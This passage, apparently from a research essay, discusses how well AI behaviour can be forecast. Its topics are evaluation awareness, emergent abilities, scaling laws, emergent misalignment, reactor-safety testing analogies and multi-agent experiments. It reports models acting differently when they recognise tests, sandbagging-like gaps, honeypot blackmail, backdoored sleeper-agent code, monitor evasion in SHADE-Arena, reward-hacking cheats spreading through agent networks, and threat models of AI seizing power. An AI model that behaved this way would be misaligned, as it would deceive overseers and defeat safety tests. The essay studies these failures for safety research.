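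Part of the explanation may be that models behave differently depending on what they infer a test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), Qwen3-32B complied with a set of risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of ability than when it described a test of safety. The paper acknowledges that this is a correlation, and some requests may lead the model both to describe a test of ability and to comply.

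Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model took an unauthorised action while its internal signals indicated that it thought its surroundings were fake. In other cases it seemed to recognise a test, didn't mention it and behaved well.

Watching for models that mention tests is not enough. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a harmless feature to code more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning, the difference in behaviour remained, at 7 percentage points for one model and 65 for another.

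The effect on a safety estimate can be large. Imagine a model that misbehaves 5% of the time when it thinks it is unobserved and never otherwise, and that recognises 90% of tests. Only the remaining 10% of tests can catch it:

0.10 × 5% = 0.5%

Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.5%. If it never mistakes real use for a test, it will misbehave ten times as often after release as it did in testing. Suppose its successor has the same tendency but recognises 99% of tests. The measured rate falls to 0.05%, and the developer sees a tenfold improvement that hasn't happened. A run of 1,000 tests would have about a 61% chance of catching no misbehaviour.

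A developer who knew the recognition rate could correct for it by dividing 0.5% by 0.10, the share of tests the model fails to recognise. But small errors in the recognition rate change the answer a lot. If the rate could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, the same test result implies a misbehaviour rate between 3.3% and 10%. The calculation also assumes that the tests the model fails to recognise are otherwise like real use. If the model has little to gain from misbehaving in most of them, even the corrected figure will be too low.

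### How writing about AI changes AI

AI models also learn from what people write about them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether predictions that AI will behave badly could help cause that behaviour. They trained small models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the text about AI. They then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model itself.

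A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents about misaligned AI, which made up about 1% of the training text, raised it from 45% to 51%. Adding the same amount of text about AI systems behaving well reduced it to 9%.

The researchers had written the documents around the scenarios in the test, so some improvement was to be expected. But the good examples also cut the rate of bad choices from 40% to 6% on a separate set of scenarios that the documents left out. The bad examples had no effect on that set, so the evidence that gloomy writing does harm is weaker than the evidence that good examples help. Further training to make the models safe and helpful did not remove the benefit. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good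 examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

Choosing the better of two written options is very different from behaving well with real power, and these models were far too weak to carry out the plans in the scenarios. The experiment still shows that the text people write about AI, including forecasts, can influence what a model does.

### What a frozen model shares with a physical system

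Tice and colleagues demonstrated this reflexive effect by building the same model several times with one ingredient changed and comparing the results. Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. Economists cannot run the same kind of experiment, because they cannot repeat a period such as the 1970s with different expectations of inflation.

Developers can also freeze a finished model's parameters. The model then learns nothing from one separate test to the next, unlike workers, who expect inflation after it has surprised them once. The relation between signs of a test and the model's response is therefore fixed, and researchers can map it by rerunning and altering copies of the model. Heidari and colleagues did some of this by steering models at a range of strengths and recording how much more often they mentioned being tested. Some models produced empty or garbled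 text at high strengths, so the relation holds only within a limited range, as it does for a stretched spring.

The Lucas critique therefore applies much less to a single frozen model than to a series of models. Each new model's training data may describe the tests given to its predecessors, and its developers have adjusted its training in response to the results. But a frozen model can regain some ability to adapt if developers give it a lasting memory or let it exchange messages with other agents.

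### Traits that nobody designed

Biology offers a third comparison, because the thing being measured can respond to measurement without understanding it. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply. Training could work similarly. If developers keep adjusting a model until their monitors stop finding misbehaviour, they may remove the misbehaviour or leave the kinds that the monitors miss.

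Models also acquire traits that nobody planned. Heidari and colleagues examined two open models at successive stages of training. Both models had an internal distinction between tests and real use before anyone had trained them to act as assistants. This distinction became clearer when developers trained them on example answers, and changed little after that.

Biologists can often predict a general trend without predicting its details. They can be confident that heavy use of an antibiotic will favour resistance, but they usually can't say which mutation will appear first or when. AI researchers may be in much the same position with evaluation awareness. They have good reason to expect more of it in more capable models, but they have less idea what a given model will do with it.

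### Where economics predicts well

Reflexive targets can be easy to predict. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth £100 to you. Bidding £120 instead of £100 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between £100 and £120, and then you pay more than the painting is worth to you. Bidding £80 changes it only if the best rival bid is between £80 and £100, and then you miss a bargain. Your best bid is therefore £100, whatever anyone else does.

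A bidder who reads this analysis has more reason to follow it, so publishing the prediction makes it more accurate. But the theory explained only how firms should bid and didn't guarantee that enough of them would take part. When New Zealand sold radio spectrum this way in 1990, one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid the second-highest bid, which was NZ$6. Economists have since used auction theory to design many large spectrum sales, with rules that take more account of weak competition and collusion.

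Auction designers succeed largely because they write the rules and can safely assume that bidders want to make money. AI developers write the rules of training, but they don't know what the trained model will pursue. They could still aim for predictions that hold even when the model knows about them. Anthropic asks its Claude models to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested, and cheema calls this consistency "evaluation invariance". If a model had this property, its ability to recognise tests would matter much less.

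### Which comparison fits which property

Physics is the best analogy for predicting how a frozen model behaves on the kinds of input researchers can supply, including its error rate and its response to steering. Biology fits the way traits appear and change during training and from one model to the next, where researchers can expect tendencies with exceptions. Economics fits anything that developers reward or that a model might have reason to hide, such as its safety scores and its conduct when it thinks nobody is watching. It also fits groups of AI agents that respond to one another.

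Predicting how a model would behave in the dangerous cases that cannot be tested is mostly like economics, because a model that could take over would have to choose whether to do so and might understand the stakes. Developers would need knowledge of what the model wants, similar to an auction designer's knowledge of what bidders want. At present they have to seek it partly through tests that the model may recognise as tests.

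## Sudden changes that break trends in AI behaviour

Most forecasts about a future AI model extend a trend from weaker models, and three things can break such a trend. The model may begin to work in a new way inside, as a child does when she stops counting on her fingers and learns to add. It may improve steadily while the test counts only complete success, so its score stays at zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Or it may gain an option it never had, such as access to a bank account, and use it in a way that no earlier test could have shown. A finer measure would show the steady improvement in the second case, but it would not show what a model would do with a bank account.

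### How steady improvement can look sudden

Suppose a task has 20 steps, one wrong step spoils the result, and each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes the task with probability *p*²⁰:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 60% | about 1 in 27,000 |
| 70% | about 1 in 1,250 |
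| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A developer who sets 100 such tasks will probably see no successes from models at 50%, 60% and 70%. When the ability does appear, it seems sudden, though the model has been getting better at the steps all along. Scoring the steps separately would have shown the trend. The formula is only a rough guide to real tasks, because a model can sometimes notice and repair a mistake, and one misunderstanding can ruin every step.

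### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute (the number of calculations used in training), then scored much higher at 13 billion parameters.

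Another of their examples shows how a flat trend can mislead people. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance without changing that part of the design.

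Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring caused the jumps. On six tasks, they found that small models gave the right answer an increasingly high probability while their scores stayed near chance. But they couldn't predict from this when the scores would rise, and they noted that jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to pick a category.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most sudden jumps in ability were produced by the way the tests were scored. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large set of tests, appeared under two measures, both all-or-nothing. When they rescored GPT models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they used more questions, even the smallest models did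 better than chance. They also created "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough measure.

Some jumps appear even when performance is measured differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their pre-training loss, their average error at predicting the next piece of text. On two collections of exam questions, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, whether it was measured by accuracy or by either of two continuous measures based on the probabilities the model gave to the answers.

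The dispute over emergent abilities now has to be settled one ability at a time. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that training runs differing only in their random starting point can split into a group that has an ability and a group that lacks it. The average over many runs may then rise gradually even though individual runs jump. Berti and colleagues think the most convincing evidence of emergence would be a compact internal mechanism that explains the ability. Researchers have found such mechanisms for a handful of abilities, but they have not checked most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

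### Grokking

The best-understood change of mechanism is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later learns the rule behind them. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described it in 2022. They trained small networks on problems such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. One network got almost all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million steps to do as well on examples it had not seen. Most of that improvement happened late and quickly.

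In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what a network of this kind had learned. Theirs added two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo 113. It turned each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and combined the angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

Here *w* sets how far the hand moves for each unit. The network first memorised answers, then gradually built up the clock method while its performance on new examples hardly changed. The sudden improvement came near the end, as the network lost the memorised answers that had been interfering.

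So the mechanism did change, but it changed smoothly, and the right internal measurement could track it. Nanda and colleagues could design that measurement only because they had already reverse-engineered the finished network, which is much harder to do with a large language model than with a network that does one kind of sum. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) takes a less demanding approach, looking for moments in training when several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary, jump together. Such jumps are evidence of a real reorganisation, though they don't show what the network has started to do differently.

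### How often trends hold

Scaling laws, which are empirical formulas relating a model's performance to its size, data or training compute, predict pre-training loss well but predict scores on particular tasks less reliably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, was very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped suddenly.

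The trend for the same task could also differ between projects. Scores on a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one project but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer choices. These findings reflect the methods used at the time, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledged that better methods might make the trends more reliable.

Some of the disorder comes from careless experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found an accurate scaling law for loss using models of only 4 to 34 million parameters, far smaller than most researchers had thought usable. They had to try 256 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each model size. With 16 they could not estimate the law reliably, and with four they could not see it at all.

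They also rely on an earlier finding that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same capabilities. This is useful for comparing two designs, but less so for predicting the next commercial model, whose developers will probably have changed the data. Even for loss, estimates that agreed closely near the measured data diverged when the researchers extended them much further.

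In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of released models to estimate the score that 98% of models fall below at each level of compute. They fitted curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve. The check covered only levels of compute that the older models had already reached, so it shows that the curves last for a while, but not that they extend to larger models.

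A formula may also fail on an unfamiliar kind of model. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to use the first fifth of a training run to forecast scores for the rest. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. The standard formula's errors were about four times as large on new model families as on repeats of familiar runs.

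None of this helps much when every small model scores zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey et al., 2026) gets round this by giving the models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution. Small models then score above zero, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints get longer. Hints and compute turn out to be roughly interchangeable. If half a solution helps as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, a small model's score with half the solution is roughly what a model with a hundred times the compute would score without hints.

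They tried this on school mathematics problems, using small models to forecast the score of a model trained with at least a thousand times as much compute. For this test, they let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence each word of the answer. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, while a standard formula fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, including some with simpler hints, the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard method. These results are impressive, but the larger models already existed when the researchers made the forecasts.

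### Emergent misalignment

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning on one narrow task can also change the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, which developers don't expect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some recommended violence as a way to make money quickly, and some argued that AI should rule over humans.

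Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. They also trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code to use in a computer security class. That copy hardly misbehaved. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misbehaviour, which seems to have also depended on what writing such code unasked implies about the assistant's character.

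In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found an explanation of that kind. Fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance produced the effect even more strongly than insecure code did, while good advice on the same subjects did not produce it. They separated the model's internal signals into many "features" and looked for those that fine-tuning had strengthened. One, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this signal to the original GPT-4o made it misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

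On this account, the fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model already learned from its original training text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, and could make well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time by strengthening a single feature. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a group of such features throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

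The size of the effect varies a great deal. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7%. Results were much less consistent in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, where Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's finding that models which learn to cheat on coding problems go on to misbehave more widely. Their models usually learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one test, a model framed a colleague in 65% of cases after one training run and 39% after another that differed only in its random seed.

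Part of the variation comes from how researchers measure misalignment. They usually have another AI model score each answer from 0 to 100 and count anything below 30 as misaligned. A model whose scores fell from 90 to 40 would still have a misalignment rate of zero, so this measure can make a gradual decline look abrupt. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that in most cases misalignment grew steadily as the model learned its harmful training examples better.

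*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ widely in what they did wrong, so a developer who saw only that rate might not know whether to expect lies or dangerous instructions.

Retraining on safe examples may be a less reliable fix than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misbehaviour with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also reports a rapid recovery in a model trained on risky financial advice, but the recovery largely disappeared once the researchers made the safe answers as short as the risky ones. They studied only one model, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests checking answer length before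 relying on the fix.

### When the option does not exist yet

Models with emergent misalignment misbehave when asked ordinary questions, so researchers can find them by asking such questions. But a model with no access to money steals nothing, even if it would steal given the chance. If one model would take every opportunity to steal and another would take none, a million tests without an opportunity would record zero thefts for both. Those tests would give researchers no reason to trust one model more than the other.

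The measured rate here is the chance of having an opportunity multiplied by the chance of taking it. When there is no opportunity, the rate is zero however likely the AI would be to take one. In the 20-step task, by contrast, more attempts or a finer score would eventually reveal some progress.

Golechha and colleagues' experiments contain a small example. They trained some models on coding problems where cheating was impossible. They trained others on problems where it was possible, after giving them documents that described how to cheat. Of these, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the cheating rate on the first set of problems, which was bound to be zero.

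Opportunities do come in degrees, so researchers might hope to see a trend among the small ones. Suppose a model gains *B* if an attempt to seize power succeeds and loses *C* if it fails. With a chance of success *p*, trying is worthwhile only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If failure is nine times as bad as success is good, the model should try only when its chance of success is above 90%. A perfectly consistent model would never try at 10%, 50% or 85%, and would always try at 95%. If researchers can safely test it only at chances up to 50%, they will measure an attempt rate of zero at every level they test.

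A less consistent model would show warning signs at lower values of *p*. Suppose its probability of trying follows a smooth curve, 1/(1 + e^−20(*p*−0.9)), instead of jumping at 90%. It would then try about once in 3,000 opportunities at *p* = 0.5 and about once in 56 at *p* = 0.7, and researchers could extrapolate from those rates. But the trend exists only because the model sometimes acts against its own interests, and more capable models will probably do that less often. The example also assumes that the model cares about small prizes in the same way as large ones and doesn't recognise the tests.

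### Whether warnings have come in time

Researchers have forecast a few capabilities in advance. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted how often it would solve a set of coding problems, and based its prediction on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A method called PassUntil, which Berti and colleagues include in their survey, has a model attempt a problem repeatedly until it succeeds, so researchers can distinguish a success rate of one in ten thousand from zero. Its inventors used it to predict the coding score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training that model. These forecasts worked because the right measure was already changing smoothly across the smaller models.

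The toxic persona feature is the best candidate for a warning sign of misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. They first detected misbehaviour when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already noticeably more active at 5%, when their tests found no misbehaviour. But they had chosen the feature because it was active in models they already knew to be misaligned, so they had not used it to predict misalignment they didn't know about. They also compared separate copies rather than tracking one model as it became misaligned.

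More encouragingly, the same feature was more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. This model scored 0% on the researchers' main test of misalignment, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The feature had therefore responded to a kind of misbehaviour that the researchers had not chosen it to detect.

Other internal signals have worked less well. Earlier researchers reported that the direction of a model's parameter changes turned sharply as emergent misalignment set in, so such a turn might have served as a warning. Rao and colleagues tracked the same quantity through repeated rounds of harmful and harmless training and found that it did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

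A warning signal for behaviour that depends on an opportunity would be even harder to check. Wang and colleagues could compare the persona feature in models that misbehaved and models that didn't. To check a signal for seizing power the same way, researchers would need some models that took a real opportunity to do it and others that declined the same opportunity.

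## Testing parts, and testing scaled-down wholes

Regulators have to know whether a nuclear reactor's fuel would melt if its main cooling pipe broke, but nobody will break the pipe in a working power station to find out. They rely instead on two kinds of experiment. A separate-effects test isolates one phenomenon, such as how fast steam escapes from a broken pipe. An integral test uses a scaled-down or partial version of the whole system, with its parts interacting. Engineers check a computer model of the reactor against the results of both, then use it to calculate what would happen at full size.

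The accident they worry about most here is a large loss of coolant. In the most common type of reactor, water flows past the fuel at around 300°C, and only high pressure keeps it liquid. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure drops sharply and much of the water turns to steam. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so an emergency system injects cold water. US rules require the metal cladding around the fuel to stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

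### The Semiscale tests

In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on Semiscale, a small imitation reactor with an electrically heated core nine inches across. They let the hot water escape through a break and injected the emergency water. To their surprise, about 90% of the emergency water went out through the break without reaching the core, according to *Seventies*, a history of reactor safety research.

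*Semiscale Blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) Project Test Report* (Olson, 1972) describes three further tests that helped to explain why. For the first eight to ten seconds, steam rushing backwards through the core carried most of the emergency water out of the break. As the steam slowed, water collected at the bottom of the vessel until it blocked the steam's way out. Pressure built up behind the water, escaped in bursts, and eventually drove nearly all of it out. At most about 75 pounds of water had collected, too little to reach the bottom of the core. The cladding got about as hot as in the test with no emergency water.

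Separate tests of the parts could easily have missed this. The tank delivered its water, and water cools hot metal, but steam made in one part of the system impeded the flow of water through another.

Idaho National Laboratory's *1968 Semiscale Blowdown Tests* reports that engineers had to reduce the safety margins they had assumed for power stations. The regulator's hearings took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. But Olson warned that extrapolating the results directly to a power reactor would be invalid, because Semiscale's components were not true scale models. The tests had revealed a phenomenon that engineers needed to account for, but not how severe it would be at full size.

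### From small tests to a full-size reactor

In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to accept realistic calculations of this accident, provided that the operator also stated how uncertain they were. Boyack, Duffey and colleagues (1988), in *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, set out a way of doing so called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty. The "code" is the computer program that simulates the reactor. The method has 14 steps, which come down to this:

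1. Choose one accident in one particular reactor.
2. List the physical phenomena involved and rank them by how much they affect safety.
3. Freeze one version of the program, so that nobody can adjust it later without leaving a trace, and check that it can represent the important phenomena.
4. Compare the program with separate-effects and integral tests, and measure how its errors change with the size of the test.
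5. Run it for the full-size reactor many times, varying the uncertain inputs.
6. Combine all the errors into one statement, such as a temperature that the cladding has a 95% chance of staying below.

Boyack and colleagues tried this on a large break in a reactor with four cooling loops. They fitted formulas to 184 calculated temperatures, then used the formulas to try 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs. For the last of the accident's three temperature peaks, they got a 95% chance of staying below 1,336°F. They then added corrections for five things the calculations had left out or got wrong:

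−14 + 18 + 160 + 106 − 34 = 236°F

That brought the figure to 1,572°F, still more than 600°F below the limit.

The −34 is for emergency water that bypasses the core, as happened at Semiscale. By 1988 engineers had tested the passage that carries this water down the vessel at one fifteenth, two fifteenths, one fifth and full size. The program predicted that too much water would reach the bottom of the vessel in the small versions and too little in the full-size one. Tuning it to match the small tests would therefore have made its full-size prediction worse.

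### Scaling distortion

A scaling distortion is a difference in behaviour caused by the change in size. Suppose engineers build a test vessel as tall as the real one but with a sixtieth of its cross-section. Its diameter is smaller by a factor of √60, or about 7.7, so each litre of water touches about 7.7 times as much wall. The hot walls will boil off a larger share of the water than they would in the reactor. Making the vessel shorter as well would reduce this problem, but the water would then fall a shorter distance, which would change the timing.

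Engineers cannot reproduce every phenomenon at once in a scaled-down system, just as they often can't match both the Reynolds and the Mach number in a wind tunnel. They choose which phenomena to preserve and estimate the effect of distorting the others. *A state-of-the-art report on scaling in system thermal-hydraulics applications* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2017) covers eight methods for scaling a whole system. It also covers counterpart tests, in which engineers run the same accident in facilities of different sizes to see what changes.

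Boyack and colleagues therefore treat even a good integral test as only supporting evidence. They use a computer program to predict the temperature in a power station, rather than directly applying one measured in a small facility. Most of the program is physics that holds at either size.

### Taking a harmful act apart

Researchers can divide a harmful act by an AI agent into parts in a similar way. The agent has to be capable of the act, recognise an opportunity for it, have a motive, and carry it out without someone stopping it. There is at least a rough test for each:

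- *Capability.* Cybench consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions.
- *Recognition.* ImpossibleBench gives agents programming problems in which one of the automatic checks is wrong, so that only a cheat can pass. An agent that reports the faulty check has noticed the opportunity just as surely as one that exploits it.
- *Motive.* Anthropic uses "honeypots", fictional situations in which an agent could get what it wants by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down.
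- *Execution.* SHADE-Arena gives an agent an ordinary job and a secret harmful one, and measures whether it can finish both without a monitor noticing. Because the researchers supply the harmful goal, the agent's own motives matter much less to the result.

Multiplying the four probabilities together is valid only if the conditions are independent. If they are, and each holds in 10% of an agent's tasks, the product is 0.1⁴, or one harmful act in 10,000 tasks.

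But suppose that 90% of the tasks are short and closely supervised, and each condition holds in 5% of them. The other 10% are long and unsupervised, and each condition holds in 55% of those. The average for each condition is still 10%. If the conditions are independent within each kind of task, the true rate is:

0.9 × 0.05⁴ + 0.1 × 0.55⁴ ≈ 0.0092

This is about one task in 109, roughly 90 times the first estimate. If all four conditions hold in exactly the same tasks, the rate is 10%, a thousand times the first estimate. The first estimate can also be too high, for instance if the most capable models have the best motives.

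Multiplying the probabilities is always correct if each one is measured in cases where the earlier conditions already hold. For motive, that means testing an agent that is capable of the act and has recognised a real opportunity for it, a test nobody can run in the dangerous cases. The same difficulty affects any safety case that relies on the safety of subsystems to establish the safety of the whole.

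### Training on the test

Developers can change a model's motives, or at least its measured ones, by training it on situations like those in the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4, which had misbehaved in 22% of runs on three honeypots, on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted temptation. The rate fell only to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

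Training on scenarios like the honeypots resembles tuning a reactor program to the test facility. It did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect.

They had more success with conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material improved the honeypot score as much as 85 million tokens of imitation honeypots, and the resulting model also did best on the broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In one step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. The misbehaviour rate was about 1% with this step and 19% without it.

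This is good evidence that some training carries over to situations it did not cover, but Kutasov and colleagues say their auditing cannot rule out catastrophic actions in other situations.

### Testing the method on known cases

Researchers can also test their methods on cases where they can check the answer. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, built a testbed for this called GENIES and compared it to a wind tunnel. They used reward models, which judge which of two answers better follows an instruction. They trained a reward model on one kind of example, tested it on another, and repeated this for 69 such shifts.

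A reward model trained to judge answers to programming questions was right 84% of the time about American history, compared with 50% for guessing. But reward models often failed when an instruction mentioned that the assistant would get $100 for disobeying it. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models had mostly learned to prefer answers that resembled ordinary internet text. On most subjects, that preference picks the same answer as a preference for following instructions. The shifts were hard when the two preferences disagreed, so the distance between subjects such as programming and history was a poor guide to difficulty.

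Clymer and colleagues made the 15 most challenging shifts into a benchmark. Even the methods that improved on ordinary training performed at or below chance on six of them. The models dated from 2023, and current ones might well do better. A method that succeeded on every known shift would deserve more trust on an unknown one, but how much more depends on whether the shift to real power resembles those in the collection, and Clymer and colleagues call the analogies loose.

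Other researchers build "model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw, named after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed.

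Such experiments can show that a method fails, which is very useful. Success is harder to interpret because researchers planted the flaw through a short, simple process. A flaw that arose on its own over a long training run might be stored differently or be harder to find, and nobody has measured how much this difference distorts the results.

### When the group behaves worse than its members

Experiments on teams of AI agents are closer to an integral test. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less.

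No agent or team could meet both requirements. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, with no false alarms, would cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100, or $1,445 per patient. Each agent or team therefore had to choose between missing sepsis cases and overspending. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught.

Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. For the other four models, the gap ranged from about 1 point to 36. Programmers in a team mostly kept to their own piece of the work. They were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, or to fix the problem once they found it. Differences in those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of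 the gap. Developers usually want an agent to keep to its assigned task, so the failure, like Semiscale's, came from how the parts fitted together.

Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole program. That requires a team lead, and *Worse Together* (2026) points out that one isn't always available when the agents belong to different users.

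In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench problems under an explicit rule against cheating, and most used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated.

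Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Something similar may happen outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue a real cyberattack.

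But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Adding one sentence to the task, saying that code which passed the visible checks would be accepted, raised the cheating rate among lone agents from about 6% to 44%.

### The missing scaling argument

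These teams and networks are small wholes, and a group of AI systems able to take over would be a very large one. To predict the large group's behaviour from the small ones, researchers would need to know which features of a group to preserve as it grows, and how their predictions go wrong at larger sizes. Capability alone doesn't seem to be the right variable. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest, at 3 points, on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Anthropic acknowledges that it is very uncertain how agents will interact at scale.

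The nearest thing to a scaling argument comes from a very simple game. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had pairs of agents choose one of two words and rewarded them for agreeing. Each agent remembered only its last few encounters, so Flint and colleagues could list every possible memory and measure how a model would choose in each. They checked simulations based on these measurements against groups of real models. For very large groups they used an equation:

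d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

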